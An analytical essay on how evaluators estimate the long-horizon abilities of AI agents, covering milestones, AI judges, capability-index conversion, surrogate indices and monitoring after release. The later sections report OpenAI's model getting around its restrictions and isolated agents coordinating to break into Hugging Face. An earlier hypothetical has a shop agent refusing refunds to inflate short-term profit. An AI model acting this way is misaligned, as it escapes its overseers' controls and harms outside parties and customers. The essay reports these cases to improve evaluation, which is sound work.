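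Epoch AI uses chess to illustrate the problem. If researchers had measured time horizons on chess, they would have concluded that computers in the early 1990s could handle tasks of hours or days. For modern chess programs, the same method would give time horizons of decades. The calculation relies on a speculative link between playing strength and thinking time, and nobody knows how well a person would play after thinking about one position for ten years. As an opposite example, Epoch AI cites a test of ordinary computer use on which people took a median of about 112 seconds per task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI system in spring 2025 managed just over 40%.

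METR (2026) ran into the same difficulty in a role-play exercise that estimated the effect of agents with a 200-hour horizon before any existed. The horizon alone wasn't enough to run the exercise, so the organisers also had to specify that the agents succeeded 80% of the time on 40-hour tasks, worked twice as fast as the fast version of Claude Opus 4.6, and wrote as well as a junior METR employee if they had the context. On work that is hard to verify, the person running the exercise decided whether the agents succeeded.

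Each of these choices could have been different. If the agents had the flatter success curve of Claude Opus 4.5, they would reach 80% success at about 19 hours instead of 40, even though their horizon would still be 200 hours. The horizon would also not show how much feedback the agents get from people, which was Kwa's question.

### Estimating difficulty indirectly

Evaluators can get more from long tasks without waiting for agents to finish them or paying people to attempt them.

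**Milestones.** The designer divides a long task into stages and records how far the agent gets. An agent that completes seven stages of a ten-stage project then scores differently from one that never starts. Evaluators can also start the agent at each stage in turn, with the earlier work already done, and multiply the success rates:

*P*(whole task) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If an agent completes each of ten stages 70% of the time, the estimate for the whole task is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. An evaluator who ran the full task 20 times would probably see no successes and couldn't distinguish 2.8% from zero.

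Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed this method in 2024. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested it the same year in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They used tasks that agents could sometimes complete, so that they could compare the estimates with the real success rates. The method gave steadier estimates than repeating the task, but the estimates were too low for many realistic tasks. An agent may reach the goal without following the designer's stages.

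The error could go the other way on a job that lasts months. If evaluators give the agent tidy work at the start of stage six, its own bad decisions from stage two can't affect the result. Epoch AI makes a related point about automation, arguing that an AI that could do every one-second task would not necessarily be able to run the economy, because splitting work into pieces creates the new problem of fitting them together. Partial credit can hide the same problem, since it would have given high scores to the DeepPlanning itineraries that met most requirements but failed as a whole.

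**AI judges** read a task, or the record of someone doing it, and estimate how long it would take a person. This costs almost nothing and works for tasks of any length. To check the estimates, evaluators have to compare them with timed human work, which is scarce for the tasks where they need a judge.

METR's speedrun study included one such comparison, in which the AI model's estimates were lower than the contestants' own. This is weak validation because it rests on six records and two people's memories, but it suggests that a judge can miss work that left no trace, such as failed ideas. OpenAI has published no such comparison for its internal figures.

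How much such errors matter depends on the question. If a judge estimates every task at half its true length, every horizon is half as long as it should be, but the doubling time is unaffected. If a judge is accurate at one hour but estimates 100-hour tasks at 50, growth from one hour to 100 would look like growth from one to 50, and the estimated doubling time would be about 18% too long. That error is tolerable for a long-run trend, but serious for an owner who wants to know whether an agent can do a particular 100-hour job.

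**Conversion from a capability index.** Evaluators can also skip long tasks altogether, as Naam did when he converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons. If the 80% horizon doubles with every five points, and a new model scores *k* points more than an old one, its estimated horizon is

*h*(new) = *h*(old) × 2^(*k*/5)

This conversion has predicted METR's own results reasonably well. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. METR's newer tests then gave about a working week. Assuming a typical slope for METR's curves, Naam's own estimate of nine hours at 80% reliability corresponds to about 45 hours at 50%. These estimates all rely on the same earlier measurements, so they are not independent.

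The conversion was a far worse guide to work inside OpenAI and Google, even if the exact size of Naam's gap is doubtful. People began using the index this way before anyone had checked it against such work.

Small errors in the rate also lead to large errors in the estimated horizon. For a model 20 points above the last one METR measured, five points per doubling gives a 16-fold longer horizon, while six gives a tenfold longer one. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the underlying problem is the lack of an *interval scale* for AI capability, one on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree means the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, a straight-line relationship between the index and the horizon may hold for the models used to find it but not for later ones. Evaluators would learn this only by running the long tasks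 that the conversion was meant to replace.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Economists who study job training have a similar problem. They may want to know how a programme affects employment over nine years, but officials have to decide whether to fund it long before then. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) describes a way to combine several early results into one estimate of the long-term effect.

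1. Take older records that contain both the early results, *S*, and the late outcome, *Y*. Use them to work out the average late outcome for people with each set of early results. This prediction is the surrogate index, *h*(*s*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*].
2. Run a new experiment in which some people receive the treatment (*W* = 1) and others do not (*W* = 0), at random. Record only the early results.
3. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the two groups:

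Estimated effect = E[*h*(*S*) | *W* = 1] − E[*h*(*S*) | *W* = 0]

The estimate is right only if the training affects the late outcome entirely through the early results. That means once a researcher knows someone's early results, learning whether that person had the training should not change the prediction. The link between early and late results must also be the same in the old records as in the new experiment.

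Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California, for which they already had nine years of data. Researchers could have estimated the effect on average employment over all nine years using employment rates from only the first year and a half, with standard errors 35% smaller. The result is impressive, but it comes from one programme, and early employment is an unusually good surrogate for later employment because it is the same thing measured sooner.

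The method can fail. Suppose a company gives an AI agent to a random half of its shops. In the company's old records, a shop's profit for the year is on average ten times its profit in the first month. The agent raises first-month profit, partly by refusing refunds, but the customers it refused gradually stop coming, so multiplying first-month profit by ten overestimates profit for the year.

| | Shops without the agent | Shops with the agent | Difference |
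|---|---|---|---|
| First-month profit | $2,000 | $3,000 | +$1,000 |
| Yearly profit predicted by the index | $20,000 | $30,000 | +$10,000 |
| Later loss from refused refunds | $0 | $15,000 | |
| Actual yearly profit | $20,000 | $15,000 | −$5,000 |

The index would lead the company to choose an agent that loses money. Data from more shops would not help, because the agent affects later profit in a way that first-month profit doesn't capture. The company could add the share of refunds refused as a second early result. But it would have to think of this in advance, and its old records would have to include human managers who refused refunds about as often as the agent does. Without such records, the company couldn't estimate how the refusals affect later profit.

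Athey and colleagues suggest checking the assumption against other outcomes. The company could test how well the index predicts profit in the third month. If those predictions are poor, there is little reason to trust the index for the twelfth month.

No published evaluation of an AI agent appears to have used a surrogate index. Evaluators use early measurements as proxies for later abilities or effects, but they don't estimate the link from old records and test it in this way. OpenAI recently proposed one such proxy, *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model, after its initial training, predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it.

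A surrogate can mislead when progress comes through a path it doesn't measure. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours, according to Lee's figures. Most of the gain came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure. An evaluator using perplexity as the only surrogate would have concluded that OpenAI's models had barely improved. Perplexity may still be useful alongside other measures, particularly as Zvi reports that OpenAI's has been improving again since GPT-5.3. Companies would also have to agree on how to measure it, because models that divide text differently get different scores.

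A proper surrogate index for long-term planning would need records of both the early behaviour and the late results of many agents, and almost no such records exist for real businesses. METR's randomised trial of programmers did not measure outcomes months later, and OpenAI's usage logs, which do cover months, lack random assignment.

Simulators may be the easiest place to start looking for surrogates, because they can run through a full year in hours. In YC-Bench, which simulates a start-up, the bank balance at two weeks would have been a poor surrogate for the final result. A better one might have been whether the agent had begun to write down which clients to avoid. Evaluators would then have to check whether the same signs predict success in real companies, where clients differ from simulated ones.

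### Watching after release

The last method is to let people use the agent and observe what happens. It is the only one of the four with real delays. Customers remember how the agent treated them, suppliers raise their prices, and a contract signed in January can go wrong in September.

Evaluators can also find rare faults quickly by observing agents after release, because 30,000 agents in use accumulate 3,000 agent-hours in six minutes. But having more agents doesn't make slow effects appear sooner, so evaluators still have to wait until September to learn about the contract.

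In a *staged release*, a company lets a small group use the agent first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions while only some of the company's staff could use it, which limited the damage. This method relies on later users resembling the first ones, but monitored employees may give an agent different work than shop owners would, and they are less likely to try to misuse it.

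Incident reports can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An evaluator who ran one agent at a time would never have seen this. The warning can also come late. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

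Usage logs provide steadier evidence. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, which was 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, the figure had more than doubled to $23,000. These amounts suggest how far people reorganise their work around agents, which no test could show, but they don't show how much of that usage was useful. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are probably sincere, but people have been poor judges of how much AI helps them.

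*Embedded evaluators* work inside a company, with access to unreleased models, internal data and staff. METR's study at Anthropic is the main example so far. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that by early December OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of the same arrangement. An embedded evaluator can ask why a metric changed, or learn that a team has stopped checking an agent's work, which no outside test would detect.

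However, most of the data remain private. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything Anthropic had redacted, so outsiders know roughly how much is missing but can't check it. Naam calls keeping the data private irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and praises OpenAI for being more open. OpenAI argues that AI companies should be legally required to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. This would help outsiders, especially if companies also had to publish how they calculate the figures.

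More data would not provide a comparison group, so the causes would remain open to dispute. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, whereas METR attributed most of it to AI. Both findings could be partly right, since the spending includes the agents. A company could learn more by giving a new agent to randomly chosen teams a few months before the others, which would also produce the records a surrogate index needs. But few companies in a race are likely to keep a tool they believe in from some of their teams.

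Long studies also outlast the models they follow. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the San Francisco shop used several Claude models in its first months. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the newest agent at the end of a year-long study would have about ten times the horizon of the one the study began with. If the owner switches models as they appear, her accounts will combine the results of several agents, but if she keeps the original for the full year, hardly anyone would still choose it by the time she learns how well it planned.
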